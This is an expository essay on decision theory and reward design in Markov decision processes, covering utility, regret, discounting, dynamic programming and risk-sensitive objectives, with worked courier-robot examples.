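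Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives the example of a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of manufactured units. She wants to accept the batch if the proportion of defective units is below some threshold and reject it otherwise, but inspecting every unit would cost too much, so she inspects only a sample. A *decision function* is a rule that specifies what she does after each result she might observe, including when she stops sampling. The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its expected loss plus the expected cost of the inspections.

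Suppose a large lot is either good, with 2% of units defective, or bad, with 20%. Accepting a bad lot costs 10, rejecting a good one costs 1, and inspecting a unit costs 0.02. The buyer compares two rules. One accepts the lot only if a sample of 5 units contains no defective units, and the other does the same with a sample of 10.

| | Risk if the lot is good | Risk if the lot is bad |
|---|---|---|
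| Inspect 5 units | 0.20 | 3.38 |
| Inspect 10 units | 0.38 | 1.27 |

Neither rule is better in both states. If 5% of lots are bad, inspecting 5 units has the lower average risk (0.36 against 0.43), but if 10% are bad, inspecting 10 does (0.47 against 0.51). A buyer with no idea how many lots are bad could use the minimax criterion, which picks the rule whose worst risk is smallest, in this case inspecting 10.

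Averaging over states requires probabilities, which many statisticians of the time did not want to assume. Wald showed that the rules they would accept were still closely tied to probabilities. The University of Bath's lecture notes *Statistical Decision Theory* define a rule as admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some state. When there are finitely many states and possible samples, a rule is admissible exactly when it minimises the average risk for some set of positive probabilities. So a statistician who assumes no probabilities but avoids inadmissible rules still chooses a rule that some probabilities would justify.

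The theorem holds for any loss function, so it doesn't help in choosing one. The Bath notes say that estimation problems seldom have an obvious loss function, and that statisticians therefore use generic ones. Suppose the courier's owner must promise a customer a delivery time. She thinks the trip will take 20 minutes with probability 0.4, 30 with probability 0.4 and 80 with probability 0.2. If the loss is the square of the error, her best promise is the mean, 36 minutes. If it is the size of the error, her best promise is the median, 30 minutes. If each minute late adds nine times as much loss as each minute early, she should promise the shortest time that she has at least a 90% chance of meeting, which is 80 minutes. Her beliefs are the same in all three cases, so using a generic loss function means assuming how much a late delivery matters, even if nobody has thought about the customer.

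### From utility to a direct reward

Later textbooks connected losses to utility. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to make modern utility theory usable for business sampling problems. Schlaifer had independently reached ideas similar to Savage's, and Savage (1972) called his work "more down to earth and less spellbound by tradition". DeGroot's textbook and Berger (1985) also derive the loss from a utility function, and the lecture slides of Harvard University's *Statistical Decision Theory* define loss as the negative of utility.

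With rewards in place of losses, the connection is

r(s, a) = Σ P(c | s, a) × U(c),

where c runs over the possible consequences, U(c) is the utility of c, and P(c | s, a) is its probability when the agent takes action a in state s. In Savage's theory the state and action leave only one possible consequence, so the sum has a single term. Designers usually describe states more coarsely, and then some chance remains.

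Suppose a prompt, intact delivery has a utility of 10 and a breakage has a utility of −20. The courier robot's fast route goes over cobbles and breaks 10% of parcels, so its direct reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The slow route breaks nothing, but its deliveries are late, which has a utility of 5. The designer can store 7 and 5, discard the utilities, and the robot will still pick the right route. The same holds when the state is uncertain, because averaging r(s, a) over the states gives the expected utility of the action.

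A designer who writes down 7 without doing this calculation is guessing its result. In Berger's example of a harder guess, an exclusive company considers selling its name product in discount stores. It can estimate the extra profit fairly easily, but the loss of prestige has no obvious scale. If the company writes down only the profit, it in effect gives prestige a utility of zero.

### When direct numbers are safe

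In some problems the designer can skip the utility function, or most of it, without risk of a wrong choice.

If each action has a known, certain consequence, only the order of the rewards matters. A robot choosing among three routes that are sure to deliver 4, 7 and 10 parcels would take the same route whether the rewards were 4, 7 and 10 or 1, 2 and 300. But this holds only if the state of the world is also known. The owner did not know whether the bridge would be open, so taking square roots changed her choice between routes A and B.

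Order is also enough when only two consequences are possible. If an action leads to the good one with probability p, its expected utility is

U(bad) + p × (U(good) − U(bad)),

which rises with p whatever the two utilities are. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss will therefore maximise its chance of winning, and so would one that got 50 and −3. Draws spoil this. Giving a draw ½ makes it exactly as good as an even chance of winning or losing, and a player who needs only a draw to win the tournament would disagree. The lot inspection example has the same difficulty. If all mistakes were equally bad, the buyer could just minimise her chance of making one, but she has to say how much worse it is to accept a bad lot than to reject a good one.

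A designer can also write down a payoff such as money or parcels if the decision maker is risk-neutral about it, or nearly so because the stakes are small. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, someone who owns 10,000 ducats and bets 100 on a fair coin values her position the same as a certain √(9,900 × 10,100), or about 9,999.5 ducats, so the risk costs her half a ducat. Betting 5,000 costs her about 1,340. For small bets, the cost is roughly the square of the stake divided by twice her wealth, so a stake ten times as large costs a hundred times as much. Small stakes add up, however, when they depend on the same event, such as a storm that closes the bridges to a firm's whole fleet. The payoff also has to include everything the decision maker cares about, which was the problem with prestige.

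Finally, the numbers may have been utilities from the start. We can ask the owner what chance of a prompt delivery, with a breakage otherwise, would be exactly as good as sending the robot by the fast route. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's question, applied to an action instead of a consequence. If she answers 0.9 for the fast route, its reward is 7, and if she answers 5/6 for the slow route, its reward is 5. She doesn't need to know the breakage rate, as long as her answers reflect it. Asking her to rate each route out of ten would not work, because nothing in that request fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between ratings.

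These questions are hard to answer well. *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* (Mou, 2015), a set of slides summarising Berger's chapter, includes his warning that people do not naturally act in accordance with a utility function and his advice to keep comparing and recomparing the options. Berger answered the claim that death is infinitely bad by arguing that nobody who really believed it would ever cross a street. The same argument applies to an owner who insists that a breakage is infinitely bad.

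### Ice on the road

If the road freezes, the chance of a breakage on the fast route rises from 10% to 30%, and the route's expected utility falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1. The slow route is still worth 5, so the robot should take it. But the reward stored for the fast route is still 7, so the robot keeps taking that route and breaks more parcels.

Ice makes a breakage more likely but no worse, so the utilities of 10 and −20 remain correct. We can use them with the new probability to recalculate the reward, and the fast route stops being worthwhile once the chance of breakage passes one in six. The number 7 combines the utilities with the old probability, and we cannot recover them from it alone. Another owner, whose parcels are insured, might value a prompt delivery at 7.5 and a breakage at 2.5. On a dry road, her fast route also has a reward of 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 7. On ice it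 is worth 6, so her robot should keep using it, although the first owner's robot should not.

Eliciting the number as a utility does not prevent this failure, because the owner was thinking of dry roads when she compared the fast route with a 0.9 chance of a prompt delivery. Certainty, one of the safe cases, can fail in the same way. If ice makes a reliable route unreliable, numbers that only had to be in the right order must now also be in the right proportion.

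One remedy is to describe the state more finely. If the designer has thought of ice, the table can have separate entries for the fast route on dry and icy roads, 7 and 1, and give the right answer in both cases. It will still be wrong when the council resurfaces the road or the depot starts using weaker boxes, unless those possibilities also have their own entries. It also has no entry for a new action, such as padding the parcels. Suppose padding halves the breakage rate on a dry road and lowers utility by 1. With the original utilities, we can calculate that the fast route with padding is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) − 1 = 7.5, which is more than the 7 it is worth without padding.

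Another remedy is to assign the rewards to outcomes. If the robot gets 10 for each prompt delivery and −20 for each breakage, its average reward on the fast route will fall to 1 when the road freezes. A robot that keeps learning can discover this, but only by breaking some parcels. The designer has then written a utility function over consequences, at least for deliveries, and must make sure the robot can detect a breakage.

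### When the action itself matters

So far the route has mattered only through its results, but the owner may also care about the route itself. If she has promised the residents of the cobbled street to keep her robot out of it, she may mind breaking the promise even if every parcel arrives intact. Effort can also matter apart from results, since a task can be tiring whether or not it succeeds.

One way to model this is to make the action part of the consequence, so that "prompt delivery after breaking a promise" has its own utility. The other keeps the utility of the results as it was and subtracts a separate cost k(a) for the action:

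r(s, a) = Σ P(c | s, a) × U(c) − k(a).

If breaking the promise carries a penalty of 3, the utility of the fast route falls from 7 to 4, and the owner should choose the slow one. The penalty has to be in units of utility, so a designer has to decide how much utility a minute or a euro is worth before subtracting it.

Subtracting a cost is simpler and doesn't require the owner to imagine the constant acts that cause trouble for Savage. But it assumes the action is equally bad whatever results from it. Suppose breaking the promise costs the owner 1 if the delivery goes well and 15 if a parcel breaks, because the residents then have to sweep up the glass. On a dry road the average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4, and subtracting 2.4 gives the right answer. On ice the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 15 = 5.2, so a stored cost of 2.4 is wrong for the same reason the stored 7 was. The description of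 the consequence then has to include the promise.

Decision theorists have usually not been strict about which of these they allow. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) use two axioms to distinguish them in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. The stricter axiom requires a person to be indifferent between any two actions whose results have the same probabilities, so the person cannot care about the promise itself. The weaker axiom requires this indifference only when the action is the same, so utility can depend on both the action and its result.

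### Regret and the level of the numbers

A designer does not have to decide how good each state of the world is. Let h(s) be any function of the state alone, and add it to every reward. The expected reward of action a becomes

Σ P(s) × [r(s, a) + h(s)] = Σ P(s) × r(s, a) + Σ P(s) × h(s).

The last term is the same for every action, so the best action does not change. Koch and colleagues also state a converse. If the probabilities are known and none is zero, the only changes that preserve all of a person's choices between policies are adding such a function and multiplying everything by a positive constant.

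The best-known use of this freedom is *regret*, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call opportunity loss. The regret of an action in a state is how much worse that action does than the best action for that state. Simon Fraser University's *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* gives the losses of a commuter who can drive, cycle, use public transport or stay at home. We get the regrets by subtracting the smallest loss in each kind of weather, 3 in rain and 0 in sun, from every loss in that weather.

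| | Car | Bike | Public transport | Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in rain | 3 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Loss in sun | 5 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Regret in rain | 0 | 5 | 2 | 22 |
| Regret in sun | 5 | 0 | 2 | 25 |

If rain and sun are equally likely, public transport has the smallest expected loss, at 3.5, compared with 4 each for the car and the bike. Its expected regret is 2, compared with 2.5 for each of the others. Each option's expected regret is 1.5 less than its expected loss, so the ranking is the same.

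This depends on averaging. Under the minimax criterion, the car and public transport tie on losses, with a worst case of 5 each, but public transport alone has the smallest worst-case regret. If we add 10 to every loss in sunny weather, the bike has the smallest worst-case loss. So someone who uses minimax does have to decide how bad sunshine is compared with rain.

It also depends on the action having no effect on the state, just as the commuter cannot change the weather. In an MDP, the agent's earlier actions affect the state, so a bonus for being in some state can change the best policy. For example, a robot that received an extra reward of 10 for every minute at the depot might stay there indefinitely.

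### Utilities that depend on what would have happened

Regret in this sense is a calculated quantity. People also feel regret, and one explanation of choices in Allais's gambles relies on that feeling. But if the feeling is proportional to what someone missed, it doesn't affect her choices either. Let x be what she gets and y what the other action would have given her. Then x − y = 2x − (x + y), and the sum x + y is the same whichever action she takes, so it cancels like any other function of the state.

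In 1982 the economist David Bell proposed a version that does not cancel, because large misses hurt more than in proportion. A result is worth

x + 1 − e^(−λ(x − y)), with λ above 0.

Koch and colleagues apply this formula to a variant of Allais's problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested in 1979. Most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In the first pair, someone who gambles has a 20% chance of getting nothing when she could have had $3,000, while someone who takes the sure $3,000 can miss out by at most $1,000. In the second pair, either choice may leave her with nothing when the other would have paid. If the two gambles are independent, choosing the smaller prize means a 15% chance of missing $4,000, which hurts much more than the 20% chance of missing $3,000 that comes with choosing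 the larger one. With λ at 0.003 or more, the formula then gives the common preferences in both pairs.

Koch and colleagues study a more general *counterfactual utility*, which can depend on the action, on what happened, and on what would have happened under every other action. Critics had objected that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and can lead to circular preferences. Koch and colleagues prove that if a person's preferences over lotteries on these longer descriptions satisfy the axioms, the person has a counterfactual utility function that is unique up to a positive affine transformation. They acknowledge that this is an immediate application of the original theorem. The result shows that caring about missed alternatives can be consistent, but not that it is reasonable. It also has the same drawback as the relabelling that made Allais's choices consistent with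 the axioms, since the person must rank combinations of results that nobody could observe together.

The preferences are circular if we look only at what people receive. Suppose someone values a gamble only by whether it beats the alternative, and there are three gambles with equally likely prizes: A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. If their outcomes are independent, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Koch and colleagues remove the cycle by the same kind of relabelling, which counts A offered against B and A offered against C as different options. They also restate a result from earlier work on regret. Choices between pairs of gambles are free of cycles, however the outcomes are correlated, only if the utility is the sum of an ordinary utility of what the person receives and a term that is the same whichever gamble she picks. That term cancels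 when the two gambles are compared, so regret has no effect on the choice.

The larger practical problem is getting evidence. In another of the paper's examples, a judge can release someone before trial or impose cash bail. Of those released, 5/6 would avoid a new arrest, and under bail 6/7 would. The judge gives preventing an arrest through bail half as much weight as avoiding causing one. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents an arrest for 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 of people and causes one for 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Half of 6/42 is less than 5/42, so the judge should release. But if bail never causes an arrest, the same overall rates imply that it prevents one for 1/42 of people, and the judge should impose it. Court records can't directly distinguish these possibilities, because nobody is both released and held to bail in the same case. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn have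 called the whole approach "dangerously misguided".

The formula for r(s, a) is not enough for such a judge, because it uses only the probability of each result under each action, and those probabilities are the same in both scenarios. The state would have to include how each person would respond to both decisions. Koch and Imai had shown earlier that the data can determine the expected utility in every case only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for what happens under each action. The 2026 paper adds the corresponding axiom, indifference to how those outcomes are correlated. When there are only two actions, an ordinary utility function leads to the same choices as one of these sums, but with three or more it may not.

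### Information and separable utility

The commuter's expected regret also measures the value of a perfect weather forecast. With the forecast, she would drive in rain and cycle in sun, for an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Without it, her best choice is public transport, with an expected loss of 3.5. The difference, 2, is both the value of the forecast and the expected regret of public transport. We can calculate it from a table of direct losses, without a utility function over consequences, provided the numbers in the table are right.

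A second decision can make the forecast more valuable. Suppose the commuter also has to dry her laundry. Hanging it outside gives a loss of 4 in rain and 0 in sun, and hanging it inside always gives a loss of 1. Without a forecast, she hangs it inside and loses 1. With one, her expected loss is 0.5, so the forecast is worth another 0.5, or 2.5 in total. The two values add because her losses add and neither decision limits the other. Another way to travel can make the forecast less valuable. If she could take a taxi for a loss of 1 in any weather, her expected loss from the journey would be 1 without a forecast and 0.5 with one, so the forecast would be worth only 0.5 for the journey.

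De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, proves that the laundry example is, in a sense, the only way to make every source of information more valuable. His decision makers have utilities defined directly on actions and a finite set of states. Suppose that M values every source of information at least as much as L does, whatever they believe beforehand. Then M's problem is equivalent to L's problem together with a second, independent decision whose utility is added to L's.

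The proof depends on how the best attainable expected utility, V, varies with a person's beliefs. For any fixed action, expected utility is a straight-line function of the probabilities. V is the highest of these lines at each point, so its graph is convex, meaning that it bends upwards or stays straight. Information spreads a person's beliefs out around their starting point, and the more V bends, the more she gains on average. Economists already knew that M values information at least as much as L, whatever their starting beliefs, exactly when V for M minus V for L is convex. De Lara's new step uses the fact that a continuous convex function of this kind is always the V of some decision problem, and that problem is the second decision.

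The paper's title is a little stronger than its theorem. "Equivalent" means that the two problems have the same V, and M's own utility function need not be a sum. M might have a single list of options that is worth as much, at every belief, as two separate decisions. So we cannot infer from how much someone values information that she thinks of her goals as separate terms to add up. But if a designer writes a reward as a sum over independent decisions, each added decision can only raise the value of information about the state the decisions share.

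De Lara notes that two successive decisions fit this pattern if the person adds the utilities of the two decisions and the state of the world is the same for both. The commuter's travel and laundry decisions meet this condition if the weather stays the same that day. The courier robot's successive trips usually do not, because each trip changes the battery charge and the parcels left for the next one.

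## Rewards that accumulate over time, from 1957

### Dynamic programming

When each decision affects the next, as with the courier robot's trips, we can work out the last decision first and then move backwards. The mathematician Richard Bellman described this method in *Dynamic Programming* (1957). *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that his study of what we now call Markov decision processes arose "in connection with an equipment replacement problem". In such a problem, the owner of an ageing machine decides each year whether to keep it or buy a new one, and this year's choice changes next year's options.

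Suppose the robot starts each day with a full or a low battery. On a full battery it can make a long round, which delivers 10 parcels and leaves the battery low, or a short round, which delivers 6 and leaves time to recharge. On a low battery it has to spend the day charging. We want it to deliver as many parcels as possible in three days. Each sum below adds the day's parcels to the most the robot can deliver on the remaining days.

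| Days left | Full battery, long round | Full battery, short round | Low battery, charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 2 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| 3 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 6 + 16 = 22 | 0 + 16 = 16 |

If it starts with a full battery, the robot should make two short rounds and then a long one, for 22 parcels. A robot that took the larger reward each morning would deliver 10, charge for a day and deliver 10 more. There are more than two million possible plans for 30 days, but filling in the table takes only one comparison per day.

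The best total from a given process state onwards is the *value* of that state, V(s). In general, with probabilities and a discount factor γ, it satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where s′ runs over the possible next process states.

If the run has no last day, there is no day to work backwards from, and V appears on both sides of the equation. *Value iteration* starts from any guess at V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each step multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, fifty steps leave at most about 0.5% of the initial one. *Policy iteration*, from Ronald Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960), starts from a policy and improves it. If the policy is to make a long round whenever the battery is full, then with γ = 0.9 a full battery is worth about 52.6 and a low one 47.4. Making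 one short round first would be worth 6 + 0.9 × 52.6, or about 53.4, so we switch to short rounds. Under the new policy, a full battery is worth 60 and a low one 54. Making one long round first would now be worth 10 + 0.9 × 54 = 58.6, which is less than 60, so we stop.

*Difference of Convex Functions Programming Applied to Control with Expert Data* (2016) lists linear programming as a third exact method. According to *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026), equations of this kind are still the basis of control theory and reinforcement learning, where the main computational difficulty is now approximating V in problems too large for a table.

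All these methods need a return that splits into this step's reward plus the rest. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, V(s′) is all we need to know about the future. We can ignore the rewards already collected because they add the same amount to every option. Both simplifications can fail if the owner cares about something other than the expected sum.

### What adding rewards assumes

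Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the owner a utility function u over whole histories but doesn't require u to be a sum over days. We can always write u as a sum, though. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, note that if we credit each step with the change it makes to u, the credits add up to the utility of the history. But the credit for a step may then depend on everything before it, so it is restrictive to assume that each reward depends only on its own step.

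Suppose the bridge is open on half of all days, and the robot will take it both today and tomorrow. In one climate the weather lasts, so the bridge is open on both days or closed on both. In another the weather alternates, so the bridge is open on exactly one of the two days. If the owner adds a utility for today's parcels to a utility for tomorrow's, the two climates are equally good, because each day has the same odds in both. If her utility is instead the square root of the two-day total, she prefers alternating weather, because it guarantees ten parcels. Its expected utility is √10, or about 3.16, compared with 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, for lasting weather.

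Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the general condition for adding utilities in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Preferences satisfy *additive independence* if they depend only on the separate odds for each attribute (here, each day's parcels), not on which values occur together. Someone who obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a utility function that is a sum over attributes exactly when this condition holds.

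An earlier result, which is easy to confuse with this one, applies to outcomes that are certain. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu considered preferences over bundles with three or more attributes. He showed that if the preferences are continuous, and a person's ranking of any group of attributes does not depend on the fixed values of the others, then a sum represents the ranking. The owner who cares about the square root of the total meets Debreu's condition, because she ranks schedules of known deliveries by their total, which is a sum. But when the bridge makes the deliveries uncertain, no sum over days represents her preferences. A designer who has checked only that the owner adds up parcels when comparing fixed schedules therefore has not shown that rewards can be added up when deliveries are uncertain.

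A sum over days could use a different function for each day. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied when these functions follow a regular pattern over an infinite future. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, reduce his intuitive axioms to two. One is that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what happens later. The other, *stationarity*, is that if two schedules have the same first day, deleting that day and moving everything else one day earlier does not change the preference between them.

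Stationarity is where the constant discount factor comes from. Suppose a sum u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + … represents the owner's preferences, where xₜ is what happens on day t. If two schedules share the same first day, she compares them by u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃) + …. By stationarity, she must rank them in the same way by u₁(x₂) + u₂(x₃) + …. Two sums that always give the same ranking can differ only by a common positive factor and added constants, so u₂ is some number ρ times u₁, u₃ is ρ times u₂, and so on. Leaving out the constants, the sum becomes

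u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …,

which is the discounted return with ρ as the discount factor. Koopmans found that, at least for broad classes of schedules, his postulates imply impatience, so he did not have to assume it. Without discounting, one extra parcel every day for ever and two extra parcels every day for ever would both add an infinite amount.

Bleichrodt and colleagues also remove a limit on utility that Koopmans had not intended. The limit arose because he imposed his axioms on every conceivable schedule. Without that limit, a schedule could improve faster than discounting shrinks it and have an infinite total, much like Menger's gambles. Their version allows unlimited utility but excludes schedules whose distant future matters too much.

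People often violate stationarity. Someone might prefer 8 parcels today to 10 tomorrow, but 10 parcels in 31 days to 8 in 30. If her tastes stay the same, she will change her mind when the thirtieth day comes. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in the model, and economists have developed hyperbolic discounting to describe such choices. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* cites a review that found "little empirical support" for discounted additive utility as a description of people, but replies that people often act irrationally. Avoiding such changes of mind is a reason to want stationarity in a machine. However, the paper objects that most justifications for discounting assume certain outcomes, while a robot's outcomes are uncertain, and its own axioms allow the discount to vary with the state and action. Bastianello and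 Faro (2019), in *Choquet expected utility across time without lotteries*, extend stationarity to Savage's uncertain states and find that a strong version of it characterises discounted expected utility.

### Caring when uncertainty ends

Suppose the robot is already committed to taking the bridge tomorrow, and a friend at the council can tell the owner tonight whether it will be open. Unlike the commuter with her weather forecast, the owner cannot act on the news, so if she maximises an expected sum of rewards, she should not care whether she hears tonight or tomorrow. Many people would care, and some would rather not know. *Temporal Risk Resolution* reports two experiments on this preference, in which people chose between lotteries that paid out on a fixed later date but whose results were decided either now or later.

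In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus extended the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries that differ in when the uncertainty ends. In their theory, the value of a stage is the average of w(r, V′), where r is the reward at that stage, V′ is the value of what follows, and w increases with V′. The Bellman equation is the special case w = r + γV′.

Suppose tomorrow is worth 1 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, today's reward is 0, and w is the square of V′. If the owner hears tonight whether the bridge will be open, she squares first and then averages, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If she hears tomorrow, V′ is already an average, ½, and its square is 0.25, so she prefers to hear tonight. If w were the square root of V′ instead, she would get 0.5 for hearing tonight and about 0.71 for waiting. The timing makes no difference only when w is a straight line in V′.

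We can still work backwards for such a person. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) shows that the recursion represents her preferences between strategies over a finite number of stages, so the standard results on strategies without memory apply. Dynamic programming therefore needs a rule that combines this step with the value of the rest, but that rule does not have to be addition.

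Economists also value this extra freedom because it can separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. In a sum of daily square roots, the same curve determines how much the owner dislikes risk on one day and how much she wants to spread parcels evenly across days. She prefers 4 parcels on each of two days to 8 and then none (a total utility of 4 against about 2.83), even though no chance is involved. Kreps and Porteus's theory can separate the two attitudes, but it usually also makes her care when she learns things. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, observed that no existing model combined that separation with consistent plans and indifference to when she learns things. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) give conditions under which all three hold for a restricted but useful set of choices about saving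 and investment.

### The courier's two days

The owner now has to plan two days of deliveries. Each day she chooses between route A, on which she is certain to deliver 4 parcels, and route B, on which she has an even chance of delivering 10 or none. Whether the bridge is open on the first day doesn't affect whether it is open on the second. She might add the square roots of the two days' parcel counts, or take the square root of the total count.

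| Plan | Sum of daily square roots | Square root of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 4.000 | 2.828 |
| One day of each | 3.581 | 2.871 |
| B, then B | 3.162 | 2.699 |
| B, then B again after 10 parcels or A after 0 | 3.372 | 2.909 |

If she adds daily square roots, the two days are separate problems with the same answer, so the robot should take A twice. This would suit a business that has different customers every day, so a good Tuesday does not make up for an empty Monday.

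If she cares about the two-day total, perhaps because a client pays by the total at the end, the best plan is to take the bridge on the first day, and again on the second only if the first attempt succeeds. If the first day yields 10 parcels, B gives ½√20 + ½√10, or about 3.82, and A gives √14, or about 3.74. If it yields none, A is better, as it was for a single day. The square root flattens as the total grows, so a good first day makes the owner less cautious. On the last day, A and B tie at a previous total of 2.25 parcels, so the robot should take the bridge if that total is 3 or more.

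A policy whose only input is the day cannot follow this plan. The best such policy uses each route once, and its value of 2.871 is as good to the owner as 8.24 parcels for certain. The best plan is as good as 8.46 for certain. The loss is small in this example, but more computing or training does not remove it, because the policy doesn't have the number that the right choice depends on.

Ordinary dynamic programming leads to the same mistake. If we solve the last day as if no parcels had been delivered yet, we choose A. Working backwards, we then choose B for the first day, which gives one day of each. Parcels already delivered add the same number to every option's total, but not the same utility, so we were wrong to ignore them when choosing for the last day.

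### Exponential utility

For one family of curves, what the robot has banked really does make no difference. Let the utility of a total of x parcels be −e^(−λx), where a larger λ means more caution. With y parcels banked, the utility is

−e^(−λ(y + x)) = e^(−λy) × (−e^(−λx)).

The banked parcels multiply the utility of every option by the same positive number, so they cannot change which option is best. At λ = 0.1, route B is as good as a guaranteed 3.8 parcels, and the robot should take A every day. At λ = 0.05, route B is as good as a guaranteed 4.4, and the robot should take B every day. The two routes are equally good at a λ of about 0.082.

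Ronald Howard and James Matheson used this in their 1972 paper *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They maximised the certainty equivalent of the reward for an agent with constant risk sensitivity, using value iteration for finite runs and policy iteration for infinite ones. For a maximising agent with our utility function, the equation for n remaining steps is

Vₙ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (1/λ) ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) e^(−λVₙ₋₁(s′)) ].

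The equation has the same form as the Bellman equation, except that a certainty equivalent replaces the average over next states. As λ approaches 0, the certainty equivalent approaches this average.

With discounting, the cancellation no longer works, so the best policy depends on the date, though the problem is still solvable. A parcel delivered t days from now adds only γᵗ to the return, so a gamble on that day has smaller stakes, and the agent acts as if its λ were λγᵗ. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the robot's effective λ falls to 0.09 on the second day and 0.081 on the third. It should take A for two days and B from then on, even though the bridge has not changed. Stratton Jaquette studied the exponential utility of discounted reward in a 1976 paper, and Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel returned to it in 1987.

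The larger drawback of exponential utility is that it makes a person's choices among gambles independent of her wealth. Suppose a gambler wins each even-money bet with probability 0.6. With a square-root utility for her final wealth, she should stake about 38% of what she has. With exponential utility and λ = 0.01 per ducat, she should stake about 20 ducats whether she owns 100 or a million. This independence makes dynamic programming easy, but it contradicts the observation Bernoulli started from, that a poor man and a rich man should treat the same lottery ticket differently.

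### Adding the banked reward to the state

The other remedy keeps the owner's utility function and gives the robot a memory. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2014), add the total collected so far, y, to the process state. All the utility comes at the end, and until then the robot only keeps count. With n steps left,

V₀(s, y) = U(y),

Vₙ(s, y) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(s′, y + r(s, a)).

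If the reward depends on chance, as on route B, we average over its possible amounts too. For the courier, one remaining day is worth 3.817 with 10 parcels banked, 2.871 with 4 and 2 with none. On the first day, route A leads to 4 banked parcels and is worth 2.871. Route B leads to 10 or none and is worth ½ × 3.817 + ½ × 2, or 2.909. The better plan therefore starts with route B, and the robot missed it when it knew only the day.

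Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, under some technical conditions, the method finds an optimal policy for any continuous, increasing utility function over a finite run. They credit the idea of carrying a summary of the past to two papers that Kreps published in 1977. For exponential utility, y drops out of their equations, as expected. In their example, a gambler chooses how much of her capital to stake on each game. Nothing needs to be added to the process state, because her capital is already the running total.

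The enlarged state also lets us add rewards again. The reward for a delivery is again the increase in √y, which now depends only on the enlarged state and the latest step, so the ordinary Bellman equation applies. Whether a reward is Markov thus depends partly on what the designer puts in the state.

But the extra memory makes the problem larger. If the robot can deliver up to 10 parcels a day for 30 days, there may be 301 possible totals, so each old process state can become 301 new ones. With discounting, Bäuerle and Rieder need another number to track the weight given to later rewards. Some goals, such as satisfying constraints or doing tasks in a certain order, require information beyond a running total.

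### What dynamic programming can optimise exactly

An owner might want to maximise something other than expected utility, such as her median day's return or the average return over her worst tenth of days, which financial analysts call *conditional value-at-risk*. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which measures of the return dynamic programming can optimise exactly in finite, undiscounted runs without adding anything to the state.

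To make the method as capable as possible, Marthe and colleagues let it store the whole probability distribution of the future return in every state, as in *distributional reinforcement learning*. The method still works backwards, choosing in each state the action whose distribution scores best on the measure. They show that it can succeed in every MDP only if the measure has two properties. One is a form of the independence axiom, needed because each choice must be right whatever would have happened in other states. The other is that adding the same amount to two returns never reverses their order, because each choice must be right whatever the agent has already collected.

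Together these leave very little. For continuous measures, independence implies an expected utility, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. If adding any amount c never changes the ranking of lotteries, then u(x + c) and u(x) represent the same preferences, so

u(x + c) = α(c) u(x) + β(c), with α(c) positive.

The only continuous, increasing functions that satisfy this for every c are straight lines and exponentials. Storing whole distributions therefore does not extend what the classical method can optimise exactly.

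The result also shows that the dispute over independence matters for computation. Buchak's cautious ticket-holder prefers a guaranteed 100 million in advance, but wants to switch to the gamble if she learns that her ticket is among the first eleven. A backward calculation settles the later choice first, so it picks the gamble there and misses the plan she prefers in advance. An agent with such preferences would have to compare whole plans and then stick to the one it chose.

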